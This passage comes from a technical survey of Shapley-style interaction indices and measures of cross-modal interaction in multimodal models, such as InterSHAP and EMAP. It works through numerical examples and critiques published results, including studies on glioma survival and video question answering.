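- Symmetry: if two players contribute equally to every coalition, swapping one for the other in a set doesn't change the set's term.
- Dummy: if a player never changes the score, every term that includes it is zero.
- Efficiency: the terms up to order k add up to v(N) − v(∅).

Dhamdhere and colleagues use a stronger dummy axiom, which also covers a player that adds the same amount to every coalition. That player's main effect must equal that amount, and its interactions must be zero.

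Consider a score that is 1 when image and text are both present and 0 otherwise. At order one, symmetry and efficiency give each player one half, and linearity carries this kind of result over to every other game. At order two the pair has a term as well. If a is each main effect and b is the interaction, the axioms require only that

2a + b = 1

The Möbius decomposition has a = 0 and b = 1, and the serial Shapley value has a = 1/4 and b = 1/2. An index that lists the Shapley values and sets every interaction to zero has a = 1/2 and b = 0, and it satisfies all four axioms too, even with the stronger dummy axiom. So the axioms don't guarantee that an index will detect an interaction.

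Replacing efficiency with other general conditions still leaves more than one index to choose from. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of indices that satisfy linearity, symmetry, monotonicity and a dummy condition for groups. Each index averages discrete derivatives with weights that depend only on the sizes of the sets involved. The family includes SII, the Banzhaf interaction index and the Möbius coefficients.

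### What each index adds

Recursion requires the interaction between two players to equal the change in one player's value when the other goes from always absent to always present, and it builds larger interactions in the same way. It gives SII when it starts from Shapley values and the Banzhaf interaction index when it starts from Banzhaf values. Neither index is efficient, which is why aggregated SII adjusts the lower-order terms.

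STII is the only index that satisfies the other four axioms and the interaction distribution axiom. Under this last axiom, if a score appears only when all members of some set are present, no smaller set below the top order may receive any of it.

Tsai and colleagues consider both of these axioms less natural than the original four. They instead require faithfulness, meaning that the terms must best fit the coalition scores in a weighted regression. Adding this requirement to the four axioms gives Faith-Shap. *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that Faith-Shap extends the description of the Shapley value as a least-squares fit, rather than the one based on random orders of arrival. The two descriptions agree at order one but lead to different indices at higher orders.

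The table compares the indices when the chosen order is at least two but smaller than the number of players. The last row is the full Möbius decomposition.

| Index | Efficiency | Recursion | Interaction distribution | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | no | yes | no | no |
| Banzhaf | no | yes | no | no |
| STII | yes | no | yes | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | no | no | yes |
| Faith-Banzhaf | no | no | no | yes |
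| Full Möbius | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The full decomposition satisfies every axiom in the table because it has no higher-order coefficients left to redistribute. The axioms conflict only when an explanation is limited to interactions below the full order.

The two Banzhaf indices also satisfy 2-efficiency, a property that concerns merging two players into one. If image and text become one player in the video example, its Banzhaf value is ½ · 0.65 + ½ · 0.90 = 0.775, which equals the sum of their separate values, 0.45 and 0.325. The merged player's Shapley value is also 0.775, but the separate Shapley values sum to 0.825. The property covers only two players at a time. Merging all three modalities gives 1.00, while the three Banzhaf values sum to 0.925.

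### The case against SII

Dhamdhere and colleagues mainly object that SII amplifies interactions. If the score is 1 only when all n players are present, the pairs' SII terms sum to n/2, while their STII terms sum to 1. Subtracting from the Shapley values to restore efficiency can then make a player's main effect negative even though the player always helps, as in the earlier example with three inputs and their product.

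Dhamdhere and colleagues also use a majority vote, in which a classifier outputs 1 when at least two of three modalities are present and 0 otherwise. A pair's discrete derivative is 1 without the third modality and −1 with it, and SII averages these to 0. STII gives the case without the third modality twice the weight of the case with it, so each pair receives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the main effects are zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues find SII's zero hard to accept, since a majority forms at exactly two modalities. They also show that, as the number of voters grows, the sum of SII over sets of all sizes diverges and keeps changing sign, although the classifier's output never exceeds 1.

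Aggregated SII doesn't solve this problem. The pair terms are zero, so it leaves the Shapley values unchanged and describes the vote as three main effects of 1/3 with no interaction. With three players, Faith-Shap gives the same result. The Möbius coefficients are 0 for each modality, 1 for each pair and −2 for all three.

SII's zero is still correct as an average, because the two inputs in each pair reinforce each other in one context and duplicate each other in the second. But a reader who sees three main effects and no interactions will wrongly conclude that the model adds up its inputs.

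### The case against STII

Tsai and colleagues object that STII assigns too much to the top-order terms. Its lower-order terms depend only on the model's output when all other inputs are absent, so the top-order terms must include everything else. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the top-order terms mix interactions of different sizes. They compare STII to a truncated Taylor series, in which the last term contains the whole remainder.

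Tsai and colleagues give the example of a team of 11 people. One person alone achieves nothing. A larger team produces one unit per person, minus a loss p for every pair, because two people may fail to cooperate. Tsai and colleagues argue that a sensible explanation would have main effects near 1 and interactions near −p. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives main effects of 0.95 and interactions of −0.091, while STII gives main effects of 0 and interactions of +0.1.

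Adding up each index's order-two terms shows how well it reproduces the output of teams of different sizes:

| Team size | Actual output | Faith-Shap | Aggregated SII | STII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 3.86 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.50 | 5.45 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| 11 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 |

Faith-Shap is close to the team's actual output for every team size except one. Aggregated SII has main effects of 0.5 and no interactions, so it shows none of the friction between people. With p = 0.2, the full team and each person alone produce 0, so all of STII's terms are zero, even though a team of five produces 3 units.

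In their second example, 11 family members each decide whether to run a wind turbine that earns 3 units. The first turbine costs nothing because the family already owns it, but building x turbines for a larger group costs x + 2 ln(x + 1). The cost of each extra turbine falls as the group grows, so one would expect positive interactions. Faith-Shap gives each pair +0.07, SII gives −0.12 and STII gives −0.29. The single-member exception alone makes the SII and STII values negative.

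In both examples, the exception is coalitions of one player, where STII is exact and Faith-Shap makes its largest error. One person alone achieves 0 in the team game, which is STII's main effect, while Faith-Shap's 0.95 is badly wrong. But when the players are patches and words, a coalition of one is an almost entirely masked input, on which the model's behaviour is least trustworthy. That seems a good reason not to let these coalitions determine all the main effects.

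### Reporting the Möbius coefficients themselves

Kang and colleagues regard the other indices as projections of the Möbius decomposition onto fewer terms. They report Möbius coefficients directly and keep the list short by limiting the number of terms instead of their order. A large three-way coefficient can then stay in the explanation while hundreds of negligible pairs are dropped.

They judge an explanation by its faithfulness, for which the usual measure is

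R² = 1 − Σ (estimate − v)² / Σ (v − mean of v)²

where both sums run over all coalitions. A value of 1 means that the terms reproduce every score, and 0 means that they do no better than always guessing the average.

For the same number of terms, explanations using Möbius coefficients were up to twice as faithful as Shapley or Banzhaf values in some examples. The advantage was clear for a breast cancer classifier and a sentiment model. It was small for a model answering multiple-choice questions about a passage, probably because a single sentence usually contained the answer. All the rival explanations in this test had only main effects, so the test supports including interactions but doesn't show that Möbius coefficients beat an order-two index.

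The same research group later switched from the Möbius transform to a Fourier transform. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that the earlier algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. A pair's Fourier coefficient is one quarter of its Banzhaf interaction index, so it averages over all contexts. In the video example, independent score errors of 0.02 gave the image–text Möbius coefficient an error of 0.04. The Banzhaf interaction averages two derivatives that each have this error, which reduces it to 0.028. The gap widens quickly with more players because there are more contexts to average.

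### Different questions

Fumagalli and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to differences in what people want to know. The pure effect of a player or interaction is its Möbius coefficient, which measures the effect when all other players are absent. The full effect is the co-Möbius coefficient, which measures the effect when all other players are present. A partial effect, such as a Shapley value or SII, averages over different sets of other players being present.

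In the video example, the pure effect of 0.30 shows whether the image would be enough by itself, and the full effect of 0.75 shows what would happen if the camera failed. The Shapley value of 0.475 is the right number for dividing credit, but it doesn't show either of these things.

The choice of index can change which inputs seem to matter. Fumagalli and colleagues decomposed the variance of a model's predictions of California house prices. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly because of its interactions with latitude and longitude. The pure effects alone would suggest that the model hardly uses income.

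Practitioners have four choices to make: whether to explain one prediction or the model's general behaviour; whether to report individual players, groups or interactions; which reference to use; and how much higher-order interactions should influence the result. Groups and interactions are easy to confuse. When the audio is absent, image and text together raise the video's score by 0.65, but only 0.15 of this is interaction. The other 0.50 is the sum of their separate effects.

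This guide narrows the choice without completing it. Anyone who wants a partial effect still has to choose between SII, STII and Faith-Shap.

### How much the choice changes the result

A common summary is the share of the total absolute effect that comes from interactions. For the video clip, it depends heavily on the index:

| Explanation | Main effects | Interactions | Interaction share | R² |
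|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1.00 | – | 0% | 0.69 |
| SII, unadjusted | 1.00 | 0.55 | 35% | −0.21 |
| STII, order two | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.96 |
| Full Möbius | 0.60 | 0.50 | 45% | 1.00 |
| Aggregated SII or Faith-Shap, order two | 0.45 | 0.55 | 55% | 0.98 |

The absolute values of the Möbius terms sum to 1.10 because the text–audio coefficient of −0.05 counts as +0.05. For the same model and clip, most of the prediction comes from interactions under aggregated SII but not under STII. The unadjusted SII terms count interactions twice, so they fit worse than guessing the average score.

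In the majority vote, the interaction share is 0% under Faith-Shap and 100% under STII, yet Faith-Shap fits the scores better, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.33. So a better fit doesn't guarantee that an index shows more accurately whether the model combines its inputs. An interaction share is hard to interpret unless the index and its order are reported with it.

### A decision guide

| Players | What to report |
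|---|---|
| Two modalities | Both main effects and the interaction, unsplit |
| Three to about five modalities | The full Möbius table |
| Many patches and words | A low-order index, with its R² |

With two modalities, aggregated SII, STII and Faith-Shap of order two all return the Möbius terms, so it doesn't matter which one is reported. Dividing the interaction term between the two modalities would hide the interaction.

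A full Möbius table has 7 terms for three modalities, 15 for four and 31 for five, which is still readable, and readers can compute any of the other indices from it. If the model might behave unreliably on heavily masked inputs, also reporting the co-Möbius coefficients shows whether the interactions look similar when the other modalities are present.

For patches and words, Faith-Shap seems the best default when the terms need to add up to the prediction. Faith-Banzhaf is better if fitting the coalition scores matters more, since no other set of terms of the same order has a higher R² over all coalitions. STII suits readers who need "main effect" to mean the effect of a player alone. Trying more than one index takes little extra compute, because Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP fits an approximate model to a sample of coalition scores and can extract up to ten indices from it.

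R² should be computed on coalitions that were not used to fit the terms. Kang, Butler and colleagues use 10,000 random maskings per input. But random masking keeps about half the players, so with 59 patches and words, nearly every test coalition contains between 18 and 41 of them. A high R² on these coalitions is little evidence that the terms fit inputs with only one or two parts missing, so anyone interested in such inputs should test on them separately.

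Reporting R² at order one also helps. In the video example, Faith-Shap's R² rises from 0.69 at order one to 0.98 at order two, so the pairs explain most of what the main effects miss. In the majority vote, it stays at 0.67, and the unexplained third is a sign of interactions among more than two players. The absence of pair terms is therefore not evidence that the model is additive. In that case, one can raise the order or merge some players.

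## Measuring interaction between whole modalities

When each modality is a single player, the interaction share from the previous section summarises a whole model in one percentage. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) turned this share into a measure called InterSHAP, which several papers from 2026 rely on.

### How InterSHAP works

1. Take one input. The score is the probability of the class that the model ranks highest for it.
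2. Compute the score for every coalition of modalities. To remove a modality, swap in the same modality from a random training example, repeat this several times and average. This is marginal replacement.
3. Build a matrix with one row and one column per modality. The entry for two different modalities is half of their SII, so each interaction appears twice, once on either side of the diagonal. Each diagonal entry is the modality's Shapley value minus the other entries in its row.
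4. Add up the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all entries.

The matrix contains the order-two terms of aggregated SII. For the pneumonia patient it is:

| | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| **Image** | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| **Text** | 0.15 | 0.30 |

InterSHAP is (0.15 + 0.15) / 0.80 = 37.5%.

This extends to a dataset in two ways. The global score averages each matrix entry over all inputs, then takes absolute values and forms the ratio. The local score forms the ratio for each input, then averages the ratios. Suppose a second patient has main effects of 0.50 and 0.60 and an interaction of −0.30 because the radiograph and the note overlap. Averaged over the two patients, the main effects are 0.35 and 0.45 and the interaction is 0, so the global score is 0%. The two patients' ratios are 37.5% and 0.30/1.40 = 21.4%, so the local score is 29.5%.

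Wenderoth and colleagues deliberately let opposite effects cancel in the global score so that it isn't inflated. Random error from the replacement samples also cancels in the global score, but not in the local score, because taking absolute values first makes every error positive. They recommend the global score for describing a model and the local score for individual inputs.

Using the predicted class also prevents a worse kind of cancellation. Under the XOR rule, for example, the label is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Each modality holds one bit, and either bit alone leaves both labels equally likely. If the score were always the probability of label 1, the interaction would be +0.5 for half the inputs and −0.5 for the rest, so the global average would be zero. With the probability of the predicted class, a perfect model has an interaction of +0.5 on every input.

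### Tests with known answers

Wenderoth and colleagues generated datasets of 20,000 samples from this rule. They drew random bits, computed the label, and hid the bits in noisy vectors of about 100 numbers, one vector per modality. In one dataset a single modality held all the information and the others held noise. In the second, each modality held one bit. In the third, every modality held the same two bits. A fourth had random labels. They trained small neural networks on each, with these global scores:

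| Dataset | Two modalities | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One modality suffices | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| One bit per modality | 98.0% | 88.8% | 64.1% |
| Same bits in every modality | 38.6% | 51.9% | 40.2% |
| Random labels | 57.8% | – | – |

For two modalities, the correct values for the first two rows are known to be 0% and 100%, and InterSHAP comes very close to both. When Wenderoth and colleagues replaced the network with the exact XOR function, InterSHAP gave 0.0% and 99.7%.

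The redundant dataset has no single correct split between main effects and interaction, because a network can read both bits from one modality or one bit from each. With two modalities, the average main effects were 0.27 and 0.03, and the interaction was +0.19 even though the modalities contain the same information. A high InterSHAP score therefore doesn't mean that the task requires both modalities.

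Random labels left nothing to learn, and the network's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes) was 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence was still about 80%, and most of the confidence above the 50% starting point came from combining the two inputs.

A low InterSHAP score can result from a network design that can't represent the interaction. The 98.0% came from a network that joins the two vectors at the input. A network that joins them just before the output layer can only add up evidence from each, so it can't represent XOR. Its InterSHAP was 0.5% and its F1 score was again about 50%.

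InterSHAP was much lower on a second family of datasets, in which the label depends on whether a sum of numbers exceeds 0.5. It was 15.1% when both modalities contributed to the sum and between 2.3% and 2.6% when only one did. Wenderoth and colleagues say the 15.1% is low because one modality alone already gives an F1 score of 79%. But a model that is additive in log-odds can apply this rule, so part of the 15.1% may come from measuring interaction on the probability scale.

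### Why the score falls with more modalities

Wenderoth and colleagues give two reasons for the fall from 98.0% to 64.1%. First, they define XOR for three or more modalities as exactly one bit being 1, so two 1s determine the label regardless of the remaining modalities. Second, the networks learned the rule less well, with F1 scores of 79.2% for three modalities and 76.4% for four, compared with over 92% for two. They can't rule out that InterSHAP also contributes, because it reports only pairs, and they suggest trying Faith-Shap or STII.

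Parity, a cleaner rule, shows that the index does contribute. The label is 1 when the number of 1s is odd, so every modality is needed for every input. A perfect model scores 0.5 for every coalition except the full one, where it scores 1. In the Möbius decomposition, the main effects and smaller interactions are all zero, and the full set has a coefficient of 0.5.

With three modalities, aggregated SII gives each pair half of this coefficient, or 0.25, and each single modality −1/6 of it, or −0.083. The pairs add up to 0.75 and the main effects to −0.25. InterSHAP takes absolute values, so the share is

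0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 75%

With four modalities, the six pairs add up to 1.00 and the main effects to −0.50, so the interaction share is 67%. For n modalities the share is n / (2(n − 1)), which approaches 50% as n grows. With more modalities, a model that only combines its inputs therefore appears to rely more on each one separately.

The datasets don't follow parity, however. (The pseudocode for generating labels prints a chain of XORs, which would be parity, but the text and the reference function both use the exactly-one rule.) The same calculation for a perfect model under each rule gives:

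| Rule | Modalities | InterSHAP | Möbius share | InterSHAP of trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 3 | 75% | 100% | – |
| Parity | 4 | 67% | 100% | – |
| Exactly one | 3 | 91.7% | 80% | 88.8% |
| Exactly one | 4 | 87.5% | 67% | 64.1% |

The Möbius column supports the first explanation, since interactions make up less of the exactly-one rule as modalities are added. But this barely changes the InterSHAP score, because InterSHAP moves the higher-order coefficients into the pairs. A perfect model would still score 87.5% with four modalities. The three-modality network is close to its target and the four-modality network is 23 points short, so imperfect learning seems to be the main reason for the drop to 64.1%. With so few modalities, it is practical to report the full Möbius table, which keeps the higher-order coefficients separate.

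### Cell types and intensive care

The first real dataset contains 7,132 blood-forming cells, with gene activity (RNA) as one modality and protein levels as the other. The task is to tell four cell types apart. InterSHAP was 1.9% for the network that joined the modalities at the input, 1.5% for one that joined them midway and 0.4% for one that joined them at the end, so these models hardly combine their inputs.

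Wenderoth and colleagues add that predictions of the two rare cell types depend largely on interactions. Their averages support this only for B-cell progenitors, where the interaction was 0.45, compared with 0.06 for RNA and 0.01 for protein. For monocyte progenitors, the interaction was 0.12, compared with 0.60 for RNA and 0.22 for protein.

Even the B-cell result needs care, because the dataset has only 97 of these cells and about 15 would be in the test set. The score with neither input is also very low, at 0.007. When the starting probability is that low, evidence that adds in log-odds produces a positive interaction in probability. Converting the average probabilities to log-odds reduces the interaction from 87% of the total effect to about 37%. This conversion is rough because it uses rounded averages, but it suggests that much of the interaction comes from measuring on the probability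 scale.

The second dataset, MIMIC-III, has 36,212 intensive-care records. One modality is a day of hourly measurements such as heart rate, and the other is five fixed facts such as age. Wenderoth and colleagues compared a simple baseline with a more elaborate model called MVAE:

| Task | Baseline | MVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient have a diagnosis from one group of disease codes? | 1.2% | 6.8% |
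| When will the patient die? (six time ranges) | 11.0% | 12.3% |

MVAE has the higher InterSHAP on both tasks, although the paper's table caption states the reverse. It isn't clear that either model benefits from fusion. On the diagnosis task, a single-modality model had an F1 score of 80.7%, compared with 56.8% for the baseline and 58.0% for MVAE. On the mortality task, models using either modality alone also did slightly better than both fused models.

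### Survival with glioma

Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) used the measure in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* to test the common assumption that fused models predict cancer survival better because they learn interactions. They had microscope images of tumour tissue and gene-expression profiles for 575 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Their models output a log-hazard, which is higher for patients expected to die sooner. They decomposed the log-hazard directly because converting it to a hazard would turn sums into products and create interactions.

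They compared four ways of joining the modalities. The C-index is the probability that a model correctly orders two random patients by survival time, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Fusion method | C-index | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Joined vectors and a standard network | 0.636 | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 3.0% |
| Bilinear (multiplies the two vectors) | 0.819 | 3.7% |
| Gated (learned weighting) | 0.807 | 4.5% |

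In every model, the images accounted for 37–44% of the total effect and gene expression for 52–60%. Swift and colleagues conclude that the better models extract more from each modality and then essentially add the results. If so, hospitals could train the image and gene models separately and share only risk scores.

The claim that interactions are small is better supported than the paper's main finding, an inverse relationship between performance and interaction. That relationship rests on one weak model and three strong ones with nearly equal C-indices, and the difference between the weak model and the gated one isn't statistically significant. In ten-fold cross-validation, the weak model's InterSHAP was 1.05% instead of 4.8%, and the paper doesn't explain why. InterSHAP depends more on what replaces a missing modality than on the fusion method. For the cross-attention model, it was 3.0%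 with the average vector, 3.5% with vectors from other patients and 12.1% with zeros.

The formula also mixes Shapley values with Möbius effects. Swift and colleagues illustrate it with scores of 0 with neither input, 0.4 with the image, 0.6 with gene expression and 1.05 with both. They report effects of 0.425 for the image and 0.6 for gene expression, and an interaction of 0.025, which is 2.4% of the total. The 0.425 is the image's Shapley value, but the 0.6 is the Möbius main effect of gene expression, whose Shapley value is 0.625. The 0.025 is only half of the interaction, and the numbers add up to 1.05 because the other half is included in the image's effect. The consistent decomposition has main effects of 0.4 and 0.6 and an interaction of 0.05, which is 4.8% of the total, twice the reported share.

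The printed formula for the overall ("global") score has a similar fault. It compares half of the interaction with full Shapley values, which already contain the interaction. On pure XOR it would give 33%, yet Swift and colleagues report 99.7% in their XOR test, so their software may not use the formula as printed. If it does, the glioma figures of 3–5% should be roughly 6–10%, which is still small. The formula also takes absolute values for each patient before adding them up, so opposite effects can't cancel, whereas they can in Wenderoth and colleagues' score.

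Swift and colleagues find the bilinear model's 3.7% striking, since it multiplies its inputs by design. The choice of reference may explain the low figure. As in the earlier product example, the interaction shrinks as the reference approaches the real input. The average vector is generally closer to patients' data than a vector of zeros is. A model that multiplies its inputs can therefore still be nearly additive for the patients it is applied to.

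Median survival was 33.6 months for patients with above-median InterSHAP and 114.0 months for the others. A weaker association remained after adjustment for age, sex, tumour type and general fitness. Swift and colleagues warn against treating InterSHAP as a clinical marker. It is computed from the model's own risk predictions, so some correlation with survival is expected.

### Earlier measures: EMAP, SHAPE and MM-SHAP

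Researchers had been asking whether models use interactions for several years before InterSHAP. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, approached it by removing the interactions from a model's predictions and checking whether accuracy fell. Their method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection), runs the model on every combination of a text and an image in the test set, including mismatched ones. The new prediction for a text and its image is

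the text's average over all images + the image's average over all texts − the overall average

Suppose a model gives these scores to two captions and two pictures, where caption 1 belongs to picture 1 and caption 2 to picture 2:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Caption 2 | 2 | 2 |

Caption 1 averages 3, picture 1 averages 3.5 and the overall average is 2.5, so EMAP changes the first pair's score from 5 to 3 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 4. The difference of 1 is the pair's interaction under marginal replacement, where the four coalitions score 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 5. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model has a smaller squared error than EMAP over all the combinations. The drawback is that 500 test pairs need 250,000 runs.

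On synthetic data that required interactions, EMAP reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. It also reduced the LXMERT model's accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks, from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. The designers of both benchmarks had balanced them so that neither the image nor the question alone would be enough.

Hessel and Lee then studied seven tasks built from social media posts, such as classifying the intent of an Instagram post or the sentiment of a tweet. In many cases, removing the interactions lowered accuracy little or not at all. This was true even for models that could represent interactions and did better than a purely additive model, so interactions usually didn't explain their advantage. Hessel and Lee leave open whether the tasks contain useful interactions that these models failed to learn. They recommend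 that researchers report EMAP for their best model alongside the accuracy of each modality alone.

EMAP and InterSHAP can disagree without either being wrong. Wenderoth and colleagues found an InterSHAP of 57.8% on random labels, but removing the interactions with EMAP changed the F1 score by only 0.6 points. EMAP detects only interactions that affect performance, and no interaction can improve performance on random labels.

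*SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) treats modalities as players in a game whose score is the model's accuracy on a dataset. A modality's contribution is its Shapley value divided by the accuracy with all modalities present. For two modalities, the cooperation score is the usual interaction, computed from accuracies. The method replaces a single missing modality with zeros. When both are missing, it uses the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, because a model's output on an all-zero input depends on arbitrary details of training.

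With more than two modalities, they merge a group into one player. The group's cooperation is that player's Shapley value minus the Shapley values its members would have without each other. In the video example, the player formed by merging image and text has a Shapley value of 0.775. The image's value is 0.30 when the text is always absent, and the text's is 0.175 when the image is always absent. The cooperation is therefore 0.775 − 0.30 − 0.175 = 0.30, which equals the pair's SII.

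Hu and colleagues found that some models mostly used the dominant modality even when the other could have helped. On tweets with images, a text-only model did as well as the multimodal ones. On a task that requires comparing two sentences, which they treated as two modalities, the models learned to use both together, and joining the inputs relatively early worked better.

SHAPE gave −47 points on the redundant dataset of Wenderoth and colleagues, who attribute this and other discrepancies to the masking and the baseline. But the formula should give a large negative value when either modality alone is nearly enough. InterSHAP drops the sign, so it can't distinguish this overlap from reinforcement.

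*MM-SHAP* (2022) returned to measuring contributions to the prediction rather than to accuracy, so it works even when a model gets every answer wrong. It computes Shapley values for words and image patches and reports the text's share of their total absolute value. The rest is the image's share. On a benchmark of correct and altered captions, the text's share averaged 62.4% for a version of the ALBEF model trained for question answering and 56.0% for a version trained to find described objects in images.

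MM-SHAP has no interaction term. When image and text are the only players, the four earlier games with identical Shapley values all have a text share of 56%, so a balanced score doesn't show that a model combines its modalities.

Work in both traditions continues. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) again uses predictive performance as the score and adds uncertainty intervals to the Shapley values. It trains a separate predictor for each set of modalities, which avoids the strange inputs that masking can create. However, the results describe what a learning method can get from the data rather than how one trained model behaves.

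### Video models

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, extend this kind of analysis to multiple-choice questions about videos. They treat the video, question and answer options as three modalities, and each frame and word as a player. They estimate Shapley values from 5,000 coalitions per question, testing six models on 50 to 60 questions from each of four benchmarks.

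They report two shares, because a long video has many more players than a short question. One adds up the absolute Shapley values in each modality, and the other averages them per frame or word before comparing. For VideoLLaMA3, which received up to 180 frames, the results on the EgoSchema benchmark were:

| | Video | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total | 30% | 14% | 56% |
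| Share per frame or word | 14% | 40% | 46% |

The question seems unimportant by one measure but nearly as important as the answers by the other. Pollard and Wray conclude that models generally underuse video and that much of the task is telling the answer options apart. Masking supports the second conclusion. LLaVA-Video answered 72% of the EgoSchema questions correctly, and blanking out the question raised its accuracy by 4 points, or just two questions out of 50. Blanking out the video lowered accuracy by 26 points, so the video mattered despite having only 15% of the total Shapley share.

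Adding more wrong answers increased the contributions of video and question. This is an easy way to make a benchmark depend more on its video, though the effect on accuracy was less consistent. With ten extra options, masking the video reduced VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 40% on EgoSchema but by only 15% on LVBench, where masking had reduced it by 20 points with the original options.

These shares have no interaction term either, so they can't show whether the model used the question to interpret the video.

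### Does a higher score mean a better model?

Several training methods published in 2026 are designed to make models use synergy, which is information available only from the modalities together. Their papers cite a rise in InterSHAP as evidence of success. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) penalises a model for depending too strongly on any one modality and rewards it when the fused prediction beats the average of the single-modality predictions. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (MIIB; Wen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate part of the network for synergy. *InfMasking* (2026) also compares InterSHAP values, over eight training runs.

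| Method | Dataset | InterSHAP without | InterSHAP with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCR | CREMA-D (emotions) | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| MSCR | AVE (events) | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| MSCR | UCF101 (actions) | 12.1% | 18.2% |
| MIIB | UR-FUNNY (humour) | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| MIIB | MIMIC (intensive care) | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| InfMasking | MUTE | 0.25% | 8.9% |
| InfMasking | MAMI | 3.8% | 6.7% |

*HRIL* (2026) reports the highest average InterSHAP among the methods it compares on UR-FUNNY and on MOSI, a sentiment dataset. All four methods come from overlapping groups of authors, so they are weak evidence that the field has adopted InterSHAP as a standard measure.

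In the three MSCR comparisons, accuracy also rose, but only by 1.3 to 1.9 points, while InterSHAP rose by half or doubled. Chen, Wen and colleagues also count how often the fused model is right when both single-modality predictions are wrong. On CREMA-D, this rose from 5.9% to 10.0%. Being right in these cases doesn't require an interaction either. If the image gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the text gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the separate predictions are A and B, but C has the highest average probability.

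Wen and colleagues found that the increases in the table were statistically significant over 15 training runs. However, they found InterSHAP too variable to compare methods on MOSI, which has 686 test examples, or on a sarcasm dataset with 138. This casts some doubt on the MOSI result for HRIL.

InterSHAP is a ratio, so even a reliable increase can come from smaller main effects rather than stronger interaction. In the pneumonia example, halving both main effects raises InterSHAP from 37.5% to 54.5% with the interaction unchanged. MSCR's penalty for relying too heavily on one modality could raise InterSHAP in this way, although it also discourages some interactions.

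Greater confidence can have the same result. Suppose a model's log-odds start at 0 and each modality adds 1. The model is additive in log-odds, but its InterSHAP is 15% because the measure uses probabilities. If training doubles each contribution to 2, InterSHAP rises to 27%, even though every prediction still favours the same class.

A higher InterSHAP score is therefore not by itself evidence of a better model. The network trained on random labels had a high score but no predictive skill, MVAE had a higher score than the baseline but performed worse than a single modality, and the best glioma models were close to additive. A low score is informative when the task clearly requires both inputs, as with the network that couldn't learn XOR.

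EMAP offers a more direct test of the claim that a training method improves synergy. The test is to remove the interactions from both the old and the new model and compare their accuracy again. If the new model is still ahead by as much as before, its advantage didn't come from interactions.

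## Measuring interaction between image regions and words

A clinician who wants to know which part of a radiograph a model matched with which phrase in the report needs an analysis with patches and tokens as players, because a percentage for the whole image is too coarse. The definitions stay the same, but the numbers of pairs and coalitions grow quickly. The 49 patches and ten tokens of the earlier example form 1,711 pairs, of which 490 join a patch to a token, 1,176 join two patches and 45 join two tokens. They also form about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ coalitions, too many to fill in the whole table. Practical methods report terms for single players and pairs, or for pairs alone, and estimate them from a sample of masked inputs or from gradients.

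The interaction between the whole image and the whole caption is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all sets that contain at least one patch and one token. Some of these sets have three or more elements, so the 490 patch–token terms of an order-two index don't generally add up to the total interaction.

### Two encoders and a dot product

The structure of CLIP and similar models makes these interactions unusually easy to study. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and another does the same for the caption. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. To compute it, the model divides each embedding by its length, then takes their dot product by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

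Let g(A) be the normalised image embedding when only the patches in A are present, and h(B) the normalised text embedding when only the tokens in B are present. Then

v(A ∪ B) = g(A) · h(B)

The discrete derivative of a patch i and a token j in this context has the usual four terms, and they factorise:

g(A ∪ {i}) · h(B ∪ {j}) − g(A ∪ {i}) · h(B) − g(A) · h(B ∪ {j}) + g(A) · h(B)
= [g(A ∪ {i}) − g(A)] · [h(B ∪ {j}) − h(B)]

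The interaction is the dot product of the change the patch makes to the image embedding and the change the token makes to the text embedding. It is positive if the changes point in similar directions, negative if they point in opposite directions, and zero if they are perpendicular or either change is zero.

Take invented embeddings with two entries each. Adding a patch that shows a dog moves the image embedding from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8), a change of (0.6, −0.2). Adding the word "dog" moves the text embedding from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), a change of (0.2, −0.2). The dot product of the changes is 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. The four scores agree:

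| Added to the context | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.80 |
| patch only | 1.00 |
| word only | 0.60 |
| both | 0.96 |

The patch raises the similarity score by 0.20 without the word and by 0.36 with it. The word lowers the score by 0.20 without the patch and by 0.04 with it. An interaction can therefore be positive even when one of the two parts lowers the score.

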